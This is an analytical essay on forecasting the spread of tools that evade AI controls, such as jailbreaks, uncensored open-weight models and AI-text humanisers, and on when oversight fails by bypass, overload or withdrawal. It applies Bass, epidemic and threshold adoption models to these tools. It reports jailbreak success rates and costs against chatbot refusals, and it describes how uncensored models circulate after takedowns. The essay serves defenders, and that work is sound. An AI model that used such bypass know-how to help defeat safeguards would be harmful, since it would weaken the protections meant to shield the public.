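# Forecasting the spread of tools that evade AI controls, and when oversight breaks

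## What is being forecast, and what it means for oversight to break

Controls on artificial intelligence are the technical measures, platform rules and laws that limit what people do with AI systems. Companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, universities run essays through software that looks for machine-written prose, websites take down banned material, and governments require labels on synthetic video. People get past these controls with evasion tools, which can be prompts, programs, services or modified models. Some of these tools spread widely, while others are only ever used by a few specialists. A forecaster treats an evasion tool like any other new product or habit and predicts how many people will adopt it, how fast, and whether the control will still work once they have.

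An "oversight regime" is a rule on AI use together with the people and systems that detect and punish breaches. The rule and its enforcement often fail separately.

### Controls and the tools that defeat them

Refusals are the first control a chatbot user encounters. Developers train language models to refuse requests for, say, help with a biological weapon, and many add monitoring programs that block harmful output before the user sees it, as the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In the simplest case, someone copies a prompt from a forum, pastes it in and receives an answer that the model would otherwise have refused to give. Some models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter their parameters. An uncensored model is an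 open-weight model that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Its users need no jailbreak, and the original developer cannot fix a copy that runs on someone else's computer.

Detectors of AI-written text score a document for signs that a machine wrote it. In a 2025 survey of US public-school teachers of grades six to twelve, cited by Fortune (2026), 43% said they used detectors regularly and another 27% said they had tried them. A humaniser rewrites AI-written text so that detectors classify it as human writing. A student can have a chatbot draft an essay, run the draft through a humaniser and hand in the result. Detector makers are trying to catch humanised text too. THE Journal's *New Turnitin Bypasser Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools* (2025) describes a feature that Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI-detection software, built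 to find such text.

Hosting rules govern what a website will store and pass on, and some have the force of law. Since 19 May 2026, platforms in the United States have had to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), the federal agency that enforces the duty. Hosting rules usually fail because a copy exists somewhere else. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of who makes and distributes such models, describes an account that had published 936 repackaged uncensored models on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The account's profile and files later vanished from the site, but copies of the models still circulate.

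Laws can cover conduct that no single company controls. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) require visible labels on AI content that might mislead the public, plus hidden labels in the file data. Article 10 forbids anyone to remove the labels maliciously or to supply tools for doing so. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) still describes a thriving supply of these tools, free and paid, for people who want to pass off an AI-made clip as real footage.

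European Union law bars providers from selling AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the systems have adequate technical safeguards against that use, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The law therefore depends on those safeguards, and anything that defeats them also weakens the law.

### Tools, downloads, people and harm

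The spread of tools that evade AI controls can mean the number of tools published, the number of downloads, the number of users, or the amount of harm those users do. Writers often switch between these quantities, which change differently over time.

One thing to forecast is how many tools are published. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, 8,164 repackaged copies and, on the code-sharing site GitHub, 1,643 applications that use or recommend such models. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025, with the acceleration beginning in mid-2025. Output of original models jumped only in November 2025, from roughly 89 a month to roughly 338, when a program that automates the work came into use. Applications therefore accelerated before the supply of models did, so that supply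 was not a leading indicator of use. 10a Labs attributed the growth in applications to easier access, but the only evidence for this is that the timing fits. Counting applications comes closer to measuring use than counting models does, but it doesn't show how many people use them. The exact totals may also be somewhat off, because a language model sorted all the entries without a human check.

Downloads seem to be a better measure of spread than the number of models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports over 34,000 models on one sharing site that their makers had tagged as imitating a celebrity. Together, these models had 14,908,183 downloads. That averages about 440 per model, but a hundred models could have received nearly all of them. So a forecast that the number of models will double next year implies very little about downloads.

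Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* defines a download as any request to its servers for certain files, including requests that fetch only a file's header. Copying a whole folder in one common format for compressed models registers several downloads at once, and uncensored models circulate in that format, among others. In June 2026 a user of the company's forum reported, in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), that the "all-time" counts of three popular, ordinary models had fallen by between 3.6% and 10.4% in five days. A staff member answered that this was a known issue. Download counts can also understate use, because one download can serve many people. 10a Labs found 110 applications that mention a link to a messaging service, where people with no technical skill can talk to an uncensored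 model that somebody else has installed.

Most adoption models describe the number of people using a tool. This is the hardest of the four to count, because people who use a forbidden tool have good reason to keep quiet. The Times Higher Education headline *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* illustrates the problem. A student who broke the rule can give the same denial on a questionnaire as one who kept it.

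Counts of harm can also mislead. NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, gives yearly totals of reports linked to generative AI in *Generative AI (GAI)*: 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Of the 2025 reports, 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI division and held no information that anyone could act on. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon had been scanning its training data for known abuse images and ticking a box marked "Generative AI" when it reported a match. None of its reports concerned AI-made material, and Amazon conceded that its scans produced many false positives. For six months, the press and members of Congress had thought the surge came from new AI-made images.

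The published totals grew about 14-fold and then about 22-fold, so growth seems to be speeding up. Without Amazon's 1.1 million reports, the second figure drops to about sixfold, and growth seems to be slowing down. If the 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI division filed in 2024 are also removed from that year's total, the two figures become about eightfold and elevenfold, and growth seems to be speeding up again. So even the direction of the change depends on how many of Amazon's reports a forecaster removes and from which years.

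A forecast of one quantity can be turned into a forecast of the next only with a conversion rate, such as downloads per user or harmful acts per user. That rate has to hold steady for the length of the forecast, and there is little reason to expect it to. For example, downloads may follow an S-curve and level off while the number of users keeps climbing, because one popular application gives them all access to a single model.

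### Three kinds of breakdown

The forecast's end point needs as much care as its curve, because "the control failed" can describe three different events, called bypass, overload and withdrawal here.

Bypass means that the control no longer stops a user who wants to get past it. It can be observed in how much money, how many hours or how many attempts getting past the control takes. Under a strict reading of the definition, every chatbot that AISI had tested by December 2025 fails, since its experts had found a universal jailbreak (one that works across many kinds of harmful request) for each of them. But the time required had changed a great deal. For two systems released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second. The *Second Key Update* to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua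 Bengio chairs, reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts. By July 2026, products differed widely. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that two held and two broke for under $300.

The expert in the ten-minute attack was quick because someone else had already found and published the weakness, whereas the seven-hour attack had to be new. Needing seven hours of expert work keeps most people out until the expert shares the attack, after which others only have to copy it. Bypass can therefore happen when almost nobody is using the attack. The developer of a hosted system can also reverse a bypass by fixing the weakness, but nobody can do this for an open-weight model already on other people's machines.

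Enforcement capacity is the number of breaches that an overseer can investigate and punish in a given period. Overload sets in when breaches exceed that capacity by so much that enforcers can punish only a small share of them, so that share is the measure to track. According to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, one campaign removed 960,000 items in two months, while people in China upload more than 130 million videos a day. At that rate, they upload about 7.8 billion videos in two months. If one in a thousand broke the labelling rule, there would be 7.8 million breaches, about eight times the number of items the campaign removed, and some of those items were removed for other faults.

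The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption. Enforcers rarely know how many breaches occur, which makes the punished share a weak sign of overload. Spot checks are a rough substitute for that count. Observers who looked through major Chinese platforms in February and June 2026 still found many unlabelled AI videos after successive campaigns. But according to the same study, regulators there aim to keep breaches within a tolerable range and use periodic campaigns as a deterrent. If so, a regime can operate with a low punished share for years. Overload is therefore a matter of degree, and forecasters need to state a cut-off before they can forecast its date.

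Withdrawal happens when an institution decides to drop the rule or the means of enforcing it. It is the easiest kind of breakdown to put a date on, because the institution announces it publicly. In February 2026 Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector, though it still treats unauthorised use of AI as misconduct. The vice provost, Bill Davis (2026), explained the decision to instructors in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*. The university had run 148,547 pieces of work through the detector in a single term, and even a 1% rate of false alarms would have wrongly flagged about 1,485 of them if all were human-written, or fewer if some were not. A third of the AI cases that reached hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's score was the only evidence. The University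 of the Free State in South Africa went further and ended the use of AI detectors in all its faculties from 1 July 2026, also amid concern about their accuracy (du Toit, 2026).

Humanisers hardly figure in the Washington State decision. Davis mentions a "cat and mouse game" between them and detectors when explaining why the university endorses no detector, but does not list it among the reasons for the cancellation. Even a perfect forecast of how many students would adopt humanisers would not have predicted when the university dropped its detector. Davis also notes that six other research universities had already barred the detector from misconduct cases, which suggests that institutions may copy one another much as users do.

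### Time to act

Warning time is the time from the first reliable signal until the control fails. Usable warning time is what remains after subtracting the time defenders need to respond, and it can be negative. AISI uses a similar idea, the "adaptation buffer", which is the time between when defenders know of or anticipate a dangerous capability and when malicious people can use it in practice. Unlike the buffer, which concerns what AI can do, warning time concerns how long a particular control will keep working.

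The word "reliable" matters in the definition because a signal can be visible months before anyone can interpret it. The surge in Amazon's reports was visible by July 2025, but nobody outside could tell what it meant until January 2026, so a defender who waited to be sure would have lost six months. Response times also vary, from the 48 hours that US platforms have to remove an image to more than a year for a legislature, so six months' warning is ample for a platform but not enough for a legislature. The European Commission proposed the amending law that came to include the ban on "nudifier" systems on 19 November 2025. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, but the ban itself was set to apply from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

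WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) says that Washington State University lost its AI detector "mid-semester with very little warning". It adds that the subscription renewal date determined the timing and that staff would have benefited from more notice. The university advised redesigning assessments so that they don't depend on a detector, which is slow work for anyone already halfway through a course.

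Forecasting can help only if someone can predict an evasion tool's adoption curve from its early part while defenders still have time to use the prediction.

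## Growth-curve models and how early they can be trusted

Adoption of successful new products tends to follow an S-curve. Few people adopt at first, then many adopt within a short time, and growth slows once most people who want the product have it. In 1969 the American marketing scholar Frank Bass turned this pattern into an equation for forecasting sales of household durables, and forecasters still start from it. The equation fits completed S-curves well, but a defender has only the beginning of the curve, which contains much less information about the rest than one might hope.

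### The Bass model

Suppose that m people will eventually adopt a tool, so that m is the saturation level, and that N of them have adopted so far. In the Bass model, each of the remaining m − N people adopts at the rate p + qN/m. The constant p is the rate at which people adopt on their own, say after reading about the tool in the news. The term qN/m is the rate at which they copy others, and it rises smoothly with the share who have already adopted (in threshold models, by contrast, each person waits until enough others have acted). Multiplying the rate per person by the number of people left gives the number of new adopters per unit of time:

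dN/dt = (p + qN/m)(m − N)

At launch N is zero, so new adopters arrive at the rate pm. As N grows, the first bracket grows and the second shrinks. If q is larger than p, adoption speeds up, peaks and then slows down. Jeyaraj and Sabherwal (2014) point out in *The Bass Model of Diffusion* that if p is larger, adoption is fastest at launch and declines from then on, so there is no S-curve.

The date of the peak takes a few lines of algebra. Multiplying out the brackets gives

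dN/dt = pm + (q − p)N − qN²/m

which is largest when N = m(q − p)/(2q), or just under half of m if q is much larger than p. To find out when N gets there, write F for the share N/m and solve the equation from a start at zero. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of Bass-type models, give the solution as

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

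Setting F equal to (q − p)/(2q) and solving for t gives the time of the peak:

t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

If a tool has p = 0.01 a month, about 1% of the remaining people adopt it unprompted each month. With q = 0.4, new adoption peaks after ln(40)/0.41 = 9.0 months, at 10.5% of m a month. Raising q to 0.6 brings the peak forward to ln(60)/0.61 = 6.7 months and raises it to 15.5% of m a month.

To date the peak from early data, a forecaster has to know the saturation level, m. The formula for t* doesn't include m, but it does include p and q, which can't be estimated reliably from early data unless m is already known.

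### What the first months leave open

The expanded equation shows why. In the first term, m appears only in the product pm, the number of people who adopt unprompted each month. Early data reveal this product, but 1,000 people a month could be 1% of 100,000 or 0.1% of a million. The middle term gives the difference q − p. m appears separately from p only in the last term, qN²/m, which is small while N is small. When 5% of the eventual users have adopted, the last term is 5% of the copying term qN, and noise in real counts can easily hide a difference of that size.

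For example, a hypothetical Tool A has p = 0.01, q = 0.4 and a saturation level (m) of 100,000. A hypothetical Tool B has p = 0.001, q = 0.391 and a saturation level of one million. For both, pm is 1,000 and q − p is 0.39.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Users after 1 month | 1,221 | 1,223 |
| After 3 months | 5,576 | 5,685 |
| After 6 months | 20,704 | 23,677 |
| After 9 months | 48,779 | 77,768 |
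| After 12 months | 76,837 | 218,170 |
| Month of peak | 9.0 | 15.2 |
| Saturation level | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

After three months the two differ by 2%. Published counts are not that precise. One of Hugging Face's "all-time" download totals, for example, fell by about a tenth in five days. With errors of that size, a forecaster could not confidently tell the two tools apart until about month six, when tool A is three months from its peak and tool B is more than nine months from its own.

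Three months of data can still support a decent forecast of when use will pass a level a few times higher than the current one, but a defender can learn almost nothing from them about where use will stop growing. Suppose a control fails when a tool has 20,000 users. Tool A reaches that level after 5.9 months and tool B after 5.6, so someone who confused the two after three months would still date the failure almost correctly. If the control fails at 50,000 users, the dates are 9.1 and 7.8 months, a larger error but perhaps a tolerable one. If it fails at 150,000, tool B breaks it and tool A never does.

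### How forecasts have done

Marketing scholars have tested the Bass model on real products for decades. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications from 15 articles. The averages usually quoted from it are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, which put the peak in new adoptions about 6.2 years after launch. Tool A above has nearly the same q, but per month, so it spreads by copying about twelve times as fast as the average product in those studies. That speed is only a guess about software.

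The classic study of how these estimates go wrong is Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*. They noticed that in published work the estimated saturation level, m, was often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed, which implied that growth was about to stop wherever the data ended. They then refitted the model to twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. On average, as observed adoption rose by 10%, the estimate of m rose by about 5%, q fell by about 10% and p rose by about 15%.

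Because real buyers don't behave exactly as Bass supposed, Van den Bulte and Lilien also tested the fits on artificial data generated from the Bass model itself. The estimates drifted by about as much as they had on real data, so the drift can occur even when the model is correct. In conditions like those of real marketing data, the fits could underestimate m and p by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. The errors depended on the noise in the data, the number of data points and how far adoption still had to go.

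If the forecast for tool A contained all three errors at once, the forecaster would use p = 0.008, q = 0.52 and a saturation level of 80,000. The predicted peak would come at 7.9 months instead of 9.0. Its predicted height would be about 10,700 new users a month, close to the true 10,500, so the height alone would not reveal the mistake. The mistake would become clear only later, when people kept adopting the tool after the predicted end of adoption. A defender who relied on the forecast would prepare for the peak a month early, which does little harm, but would relax too soon afterwards.

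Early fits don't always underestimate the saturation level, m, so raising every estimate would not reliably correct the bias. Bemmaor and Lee (2002) showed in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* that when adoption has a longer tail of latecomers than the Bass curve allows, early fits put m too high, and the estimate falls as data come in. It is hard to know whether a tool will have such a tail until the latecomers appear.

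A more flexible curve does not solve the problem, because a short series has too little data to estimate the extra parameters reliably. On twelve real data sets, Bemmaor and Lee's more flexible model beat the Bass model at forecasting one period ahead, but its accuracy fell faster at two and three periods. Van den Bulte and Lilien had also found that extra parameters made the estimates drift more.

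Published successes at dating the peak also need a careful look. Jeyaraj and Sabherwal fitted the Bass model to the adoption of electronic commerce by 536 firms and of electronic supply chains by 588. The fitted peaks fell at 9.2 and 9.6 years, close to the actual peak in year ten for both. But the fits used every year of data, including those after the peak, so they don't show that the model could have forecast it. The fits also had the problem that Van den Bulte and Lilien described. The fitted saturation levels were 80.3% and 67.5% of the firms, below the 84.3% and 73.3% that had already adopted.

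### Turning points in epidemics

Epidemiologists face the same task, usually with better counts, and have mostly found that they can recognise a turning point shortly after it happens. The method in *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* detected three turning points in Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak, each five to ten days after it occurred. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the final size of Brazil's Zika outbreaks stabilised only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

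In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) asked whether this was due to poor data or something more fundamental. They added a group of people in lockdown to a standard epidemic model and fitted it to Spain's COVID-19 cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. The model reproduced those weeks well, but the 95% range of its forecast included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. The lockdown produced a peak for only 26% of the parameter values compatible with the data. The peak came around 18 April.

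This is less of a failure than it might seem, because events with a 26% probability happen about a quarter of the time. Spain also tightened its lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended, which may have changed the outcome. Forecasts of evasion tools have the same weakness, because a developer who believes the forecast and fixes the flaw a tool exploits makes the forecast wrong.

Castro and colleagues ran a more telling test on artificial data. They generated an epidemic from their own equations, with no missing cases or noise, and fitted the model to the growing phase. The trajectories that fit this data still varied widely. Under the true parameters, the epidemic would escape control, yet 3% of the fitted trajectories showed it contained. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range, because exponential growth turns a small difference in a parameter into a large difference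 in case numbers a few weeks later.

They also warn against treating slower growth as a sign that the spread is about to end. In their model, a lockdown that is too weak bends the curve for a while before exponential growth resumes at a lower rate. A platform that blocks some routes to an evasion tool might bend the tool's adoption curve in the same way, and a forecaster who fitted a Bass curve to the data would mistake the bend for approaching saturation.

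### Borrowing from similar products

Forecasters sensibly address much of this by using information from outside the early data. *The Bass Model*, a technical note for marketers by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, recommends fixing m separately, for instance by surveying people about their buying plans, and then estimating only p and q from sales. That would settle the choice between tools A and B, because anyone who knew that only 100,000 people could ever want the tool would pick the first column.

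The same idea works for p and q. Sultan and colleagues used a Bayesian scheme to combine averages from past products with data on a new one. The averages get most of the weight when there are few new data, and less as observations accumulate. In *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999) studied the incubation time of household products, meaning the time between development and launch. Products with a long incubation time had a lower p and peaked later, and including incubation time in a Bayesian forecast significantly improved predictions early in a product's life.

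Incubation time probably doesn't apply to evasion tools, because someone can write a jailbreak prompt and post it within the hour. People who plan to break a rule are also unlikely to say so in a survey of intentions. For hosted services, a forecaster could at least cap m at the chatbot's number of users, but that cap may be a thousand times too high.

Even the published averages vary widely. According to *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing-research notes, mean values of p in the literature run from 0.0007 to 0.03, while mean values of q start at 0.38. With q at 0.38, the peak could come anywhere from 6.2 to 16.5 years after launch, depending on p. These averages also come from consumer products sold openly in shops. Nobody has compiled a comparable table for tools that people use in secret and that defenders are trying to shut down.

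Lilien and colleagues name a further problem, success bias. People study the spread of products that succeeded, so little is known about how failures sell, and analogies drawn from the successes will predict success for nearly anything. Nearly all AI models fail to spread widely. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, found that 249 of the 714,018 models in their data accounted for 80% of all downloads. A forecaster who uses a famous jailbreak as the analogy for a new one is likewise relying on a rare success. Forecasters should start by assuming that hardly anyone will ever use a newly published tool, and abandon that assumption only when usage counts clearly contradict it.

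Counting more often is another partial remedy. Daily or weekly data give many more points than annual data, but they also include fluctuations that yearly totals hide. Peers, Fok and Franses (2012), in *Modeling Seasonality in New Product Diffusion*, studied monthly sales of flat-screen televisions, which in Britain ran almost 90% above the average month each December. They found that ignoring seasonality does little harm when the whole curve is available, but biases both the estimates and the forecasts when only part of it is. Use of student tools is presumably seasonal too. A humaniser launched in September would gain users until the December deadlines and lose them over the holidays, and a Bass curve fitted to those four months could make the end of term look like saturation.

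Four observations are enough to run the regression, but Lilien and colleagues caution that good estimates need several periods of actual sales, by which time the firm has already made its critical investments. A defender who waits for enough data to improve the forecast similarly loses warning time.

### Tools that users drop

The Bass model assumes that nobody who adopts a product stops using it. That assumption fits refrigerators better than jailbreak prompts, which people drop once the developer has blocked them. The pressure on a control depends on how many people use a tool now, and that number can fall even though the total who have ever used it can only rise.

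Epidemiologists have a simple model for this. Let I be the share of a population that currently uses the tool, b the rate at which one user wins over others when hardly anyone has it yet, and g the rate at which users give it up. Then

dI/dt = bI(1 − I) − gI

People who quit can start again. A user stays for 1/g months on average and initially recruits b people a month, so each early user produces b/g new ones, which is called the reproduction number. Use dies out if this number is below 1, but if it is above 1, use grows until as many people start as quit each month, and levels off at a share of 1 − g/b.

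Langrené and colleagues describe a version of the Bass model with an extra term for adopters who stop. Without its random fluctuations and spontaneous adopters, that version is the epidemic equation, with q in place of b. When spontaneous adopters are included, getting the reproduction number below 1 still ends self-sustaining growth, but people keep using the tool for as long as newcomers keep finding it. Suppose b is 0.2 and g is 0.4 a month, so that the reproduction number is 0.5 and copying alone could not keep the tool in use. If 1% of non-users still find it on their own each month, use settles at about 4.6% of the population.

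Early data mislead here in much the same way as they do about m. While I is small, the equation is close to dI/dt = (b − g)I, so the first counts reveal only the difference between b and g. The outcome depends on their ratio. Imagine three tools that all start out growing at a rate of 0.3 a month:

| Monthly b | Monthly g | Reproduction number | Share using it in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 75% |
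| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.33 | 25% |

Defenders would have to cut b by three quarters to stop the first tool from spreading by copying, but only by one quarter to stop the last. The growth curve does not distinguish these tools, but how long people keep using them does. The operator of a hosted service may be able to observe this in its logs, but download counts don't record it.

Even when b and g are known exactly, chance can make the final number of users hard to predict. Drake (2005), in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, calculated how much an outbreak's final size varies when the rates are known. For outbreaks that are bound to die out, the standard deviation exceeds the average size when the reproduction number is above about 0.41 (a removal rate less than about 2.41 times the contact rate). For a tool that starts with one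 user and has a reproduction number of 0.9, the standard formula gives an average of 10 users in total and a standard deviation of 41. Most such tools reach a handful of people, and a few reach hundreds by chance.

Chance matters less when a tool starts with many users. With 100 independent first users, the average is 1,000 users and the standard deviation is about 410. So the spread of a method posted on a popular forum is easier to forecast than the spread of one passed among friends, which forecasters may never see.

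### A citation formula and 1.3 billion downloads

Bhandari and colleagues made the most direct attempt to forecast the spread of open-weight models. They borrowed a formula that describes how scientific papers collect citations, and they applied it to fine-tunes, the modified versions that people make from a base model and upload (uncensored models are one kind). For base model i, the number of fine-tunes by time t is

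c = m(e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as t increases. The parameter μ, "immediacy", sets how soon the rise happens, and σ, "longevity", sets how long it lasts. The parameter λ, "relative fitness", sets how high the curve can go. The constant m is a scaling factor, unrelated to the saturation level in the Bass model. The original work on citations set m to 30, roughly the number of references in a paper, and Bhandari and colleagues set it to 1. With m = 1, the count reaches its ceiling of e^λ − 1 when Φ reaches 1.

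Among the 50 base models with the most fine-tunes, the formula appears to fit only 30, which casts doubt on the conclusion by Bhandari and colleagues that it fits most models reasonably well. Their table marks ten of the 50 with an asterisk for a failed fit, including several popular versions of Meta's Llama. Another ten have a λ above 30,000. Those values are not meaningful estimates, since e^30,000 has over 13,000 digits, and Bhandari and colleagues treat such extreme values as a sign that the curve could not follow the data.

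The fits for the 30 models also look unreliable. The model in the first row has a λ of 21.2, which implies a ceiling of about 1.7 billion fine-tunes. By the same calculation, 19 of the 30 have ceilings above 714,018, the number of models of every kind in the paper's download data. A curve can fit the observed points closely and still level off at an absurd height, because those points lie on the part of the curve where λ, μ and σ can compensate for one another. The Bass model has the same problem, but it is worse here because λ is in an exponent.

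The paper also contains a forecast that readers can check. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025. Bhandari and colleagues used the first 20 days of download data to predict that R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of its release.

R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times by 17 September 2025, about eight months after release, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. No exact figure for day 75 seems to have been published, but a cumulative count should not fall, so it was at most about 10.9 million. Even if Hugging Face had revised the count down by a tenth between day 75 and September, the forecast would be more than a hundred times too high. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives 24.8 million downloads by 23 May 2026, sixteen months after release, which is less than 2%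 of the number forecast for day 75.

The forecast was for DeepSeek's own R1 files, but it would probably still have been far too high if copies made by other people were counted. In late January 2025, fdaudens reported in a Hugging Face post that all DeepSeek models together had been downloaded over five million times, with more than four million of those downloads coming from about 700 community versions. If R1's copies had kept up that ratio, the September total would have been about 55 million, and the forecast would still have been more than twenty times too high.

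The exponent explains much of the size of the miss. A ceiling of 10.9 million corresponds to a λ of 16.2, and a ceiling of 1.3 billion to a λ of 21.0, so a 30% error in λ can produce a more than hundredfold error in the forecast. Van den Bulte and Lilien also found 30% errors in Bass estimates, but in the Bass model a 30% error in m moves the ceiling by only 30%. The formula may not be the only cause of the miss. Bhandari and colleagues built their download series from daily readings of each model's running total, and any mistake in assembling those readings would have affected the forecast.

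Checking the forecast against outside data would have exposed the mistake. Lambert and Brand count 339 million downloads in March 2025 for about 1,500 leading open models combined, and the forecast of 1.3 billion for a single model is nearly four times that. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which covers 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, counts 2.2 billion downloads in all. This is a good argument for using priors, though ruling out 1.3 billion doesn't help a forecaster choose between 5 million and 50 million.

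The predicted shape was wrong as well. Bhandari and colleagues expected downloads to flatten after several weeks, as users moved on to newer models. According to the published counts, R1 averaged about 45,000 downloads a day until mid-September 2025 and about 56,000 a day over the following eight months. Some of these downloads may be automated, since software pipelines and bots fetch the same files repeatedly, as Lambert and Brand note. Still, downloads had not flattened after sixteen months, so anyone waiting for a plateau before estimating R1's saturation level would have had no estimate by then.

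Lambert and Brand take a more modest approach that doesn't use a curve. They divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age, so a score above 1 means the model is ahead of that mark. They find that a clear ranking of new models emerges in as little as 30 days. The first week is a poorer guide. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 19 after seven days and 20 after 180, so an early reading would have been right. But ranking MiniMax M2.1 and Kimi K2.5 by their first week would have put them in the wrong order, since MiniMax fell from 4.2 to 0.8 by day 90 while Kimi climbed from 1.6 to 9.6.

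## Threshold models of people copying one another

The Bass model treats everyone who has not yet adopted as alike, and each new user makes all of them slightly more likely to adopt. Threshold models assume that people differ. Some will break a rule before anyone else has, some will do so only after others have, and some never will. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the share of a group that must act before that person does.

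Granovetter's main example was a riot, which becomes safer to join as it grows because each rioter is less likely to be arrested. A student considering a humaniser may reason the same way once half the class uses one. Granovetter also listed strikes, voting and leaving a dull lecture as uses of the model. Researchers have since fitted a threshold model to groups of AI agents.

### A crowd of a hundred

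Suppose 100 people are in a square, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would be willing to join a lone rioter, so the riot would end there. The average threshold would rise from 49.50 to 49.51, and the number of rioters would fall from 100 to one. A reporter would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as one troublemaker among law-abiding citizens.

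Chance can produce the same contrast. Granovetter imagined a city where every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of the crowds would have nobody with a threshold of zero. Another 14% would have one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So about half the crowds would produce one rioter or none, while others from the same city could produce a large riot. Two universities with the same kind of students could also end up with very different rates of humaniser use, and a survey of average attitudes would not explain the difference.

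### Finding the tipping point

Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x. If a share x of the population uses a tool this month, then everyone with a threshold of x or less will use it next month, so next month's share is F(x). Use stops changing when

x = F(x)

The solutions are the points where the graph of F crosses the diagonal line on which the two axes are equal. Use could stay constant at any of these crossings, but Granovetter and Soong (1986) explain in *Threshold Models of Interpersonal Effects in Consumer Demand* that only some are stable. Where F passes from above the diagonal to below it, use returns to the same level after a small rise or fall. Where F passes from below to above, the crossing is a tipping point, because a few extra users attract still more and a small loss leads to a larger one.

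For example, suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (anyone with a threshold below zero acts first). F then crosses the diagonal at 0.8%, at 14.4% and just below 100%. If a tool starts with no users, its use settles at 0.8%. If something pushes its use above 14.4%, nearly everyone ends up using it.

The variation in thresholds matters as much as their average. Granovetter found that in a crowd of 100 with a mean threshold fixed at 25%, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six as the standard deviation grows to 12.2. Just past that value, the number jumps to nearly 100.

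A change in the product can have the same effect. In Granovetter and Soong's version, a lower price reduces everyone's threshold, and making a tool easier to use would presumably do the same. If the mean threshold in the example falls from 25% to 22%, use settles at 2.6%. If it falls to 21%, the lower two crossings disappear and use climbs to the upper one.

| Period | Share using the tool, mean threshold 22% | Share using the tool, mean threshold 21% |
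|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| 6 | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| 9 | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| 12 | 2.6% | 10.5% |
| 14 | 2.6% | 26.2% |
| 15 | 2.6% | 70.0% |
| 16 | 2.6% | 100% |

In the right-hand column, the number of new users shrinks in every period up to the sixth, just as it would if use were approaching saturation. A forecaster who fitted a Bass curve then would probably expect use to stop at 5% or 6%. Instead, it later goes from about 10% to 70% in three periods. The only early sign of this jump is that the number of new users stops shrinking around period seven, and the difference is a few hundredths of a percentage point.

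Adoption would remain high even if the change were reversed. Granovetter and Soong note that a firm could cut its price briefly, push sales past the tipping point and then restore the old price without losing the new customers. In the tool example, if a defender made the tool as awkward as it was originally, the mean threshold would return to 25%, but F would still cross the diagonal near 100%, and use would stay there. The mean would have to rise to about 79% before that upper crossing disappeared.

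Popularity may also put users off some evasion tools, because a developer is likely to fix a jailbreak that everyone knows about. Granovetter and Soong allow for this by giving people a second, higher threshold at which they stop. Use can then swing up and down indefinitely without any outside disturbance.

### Copying among contacts

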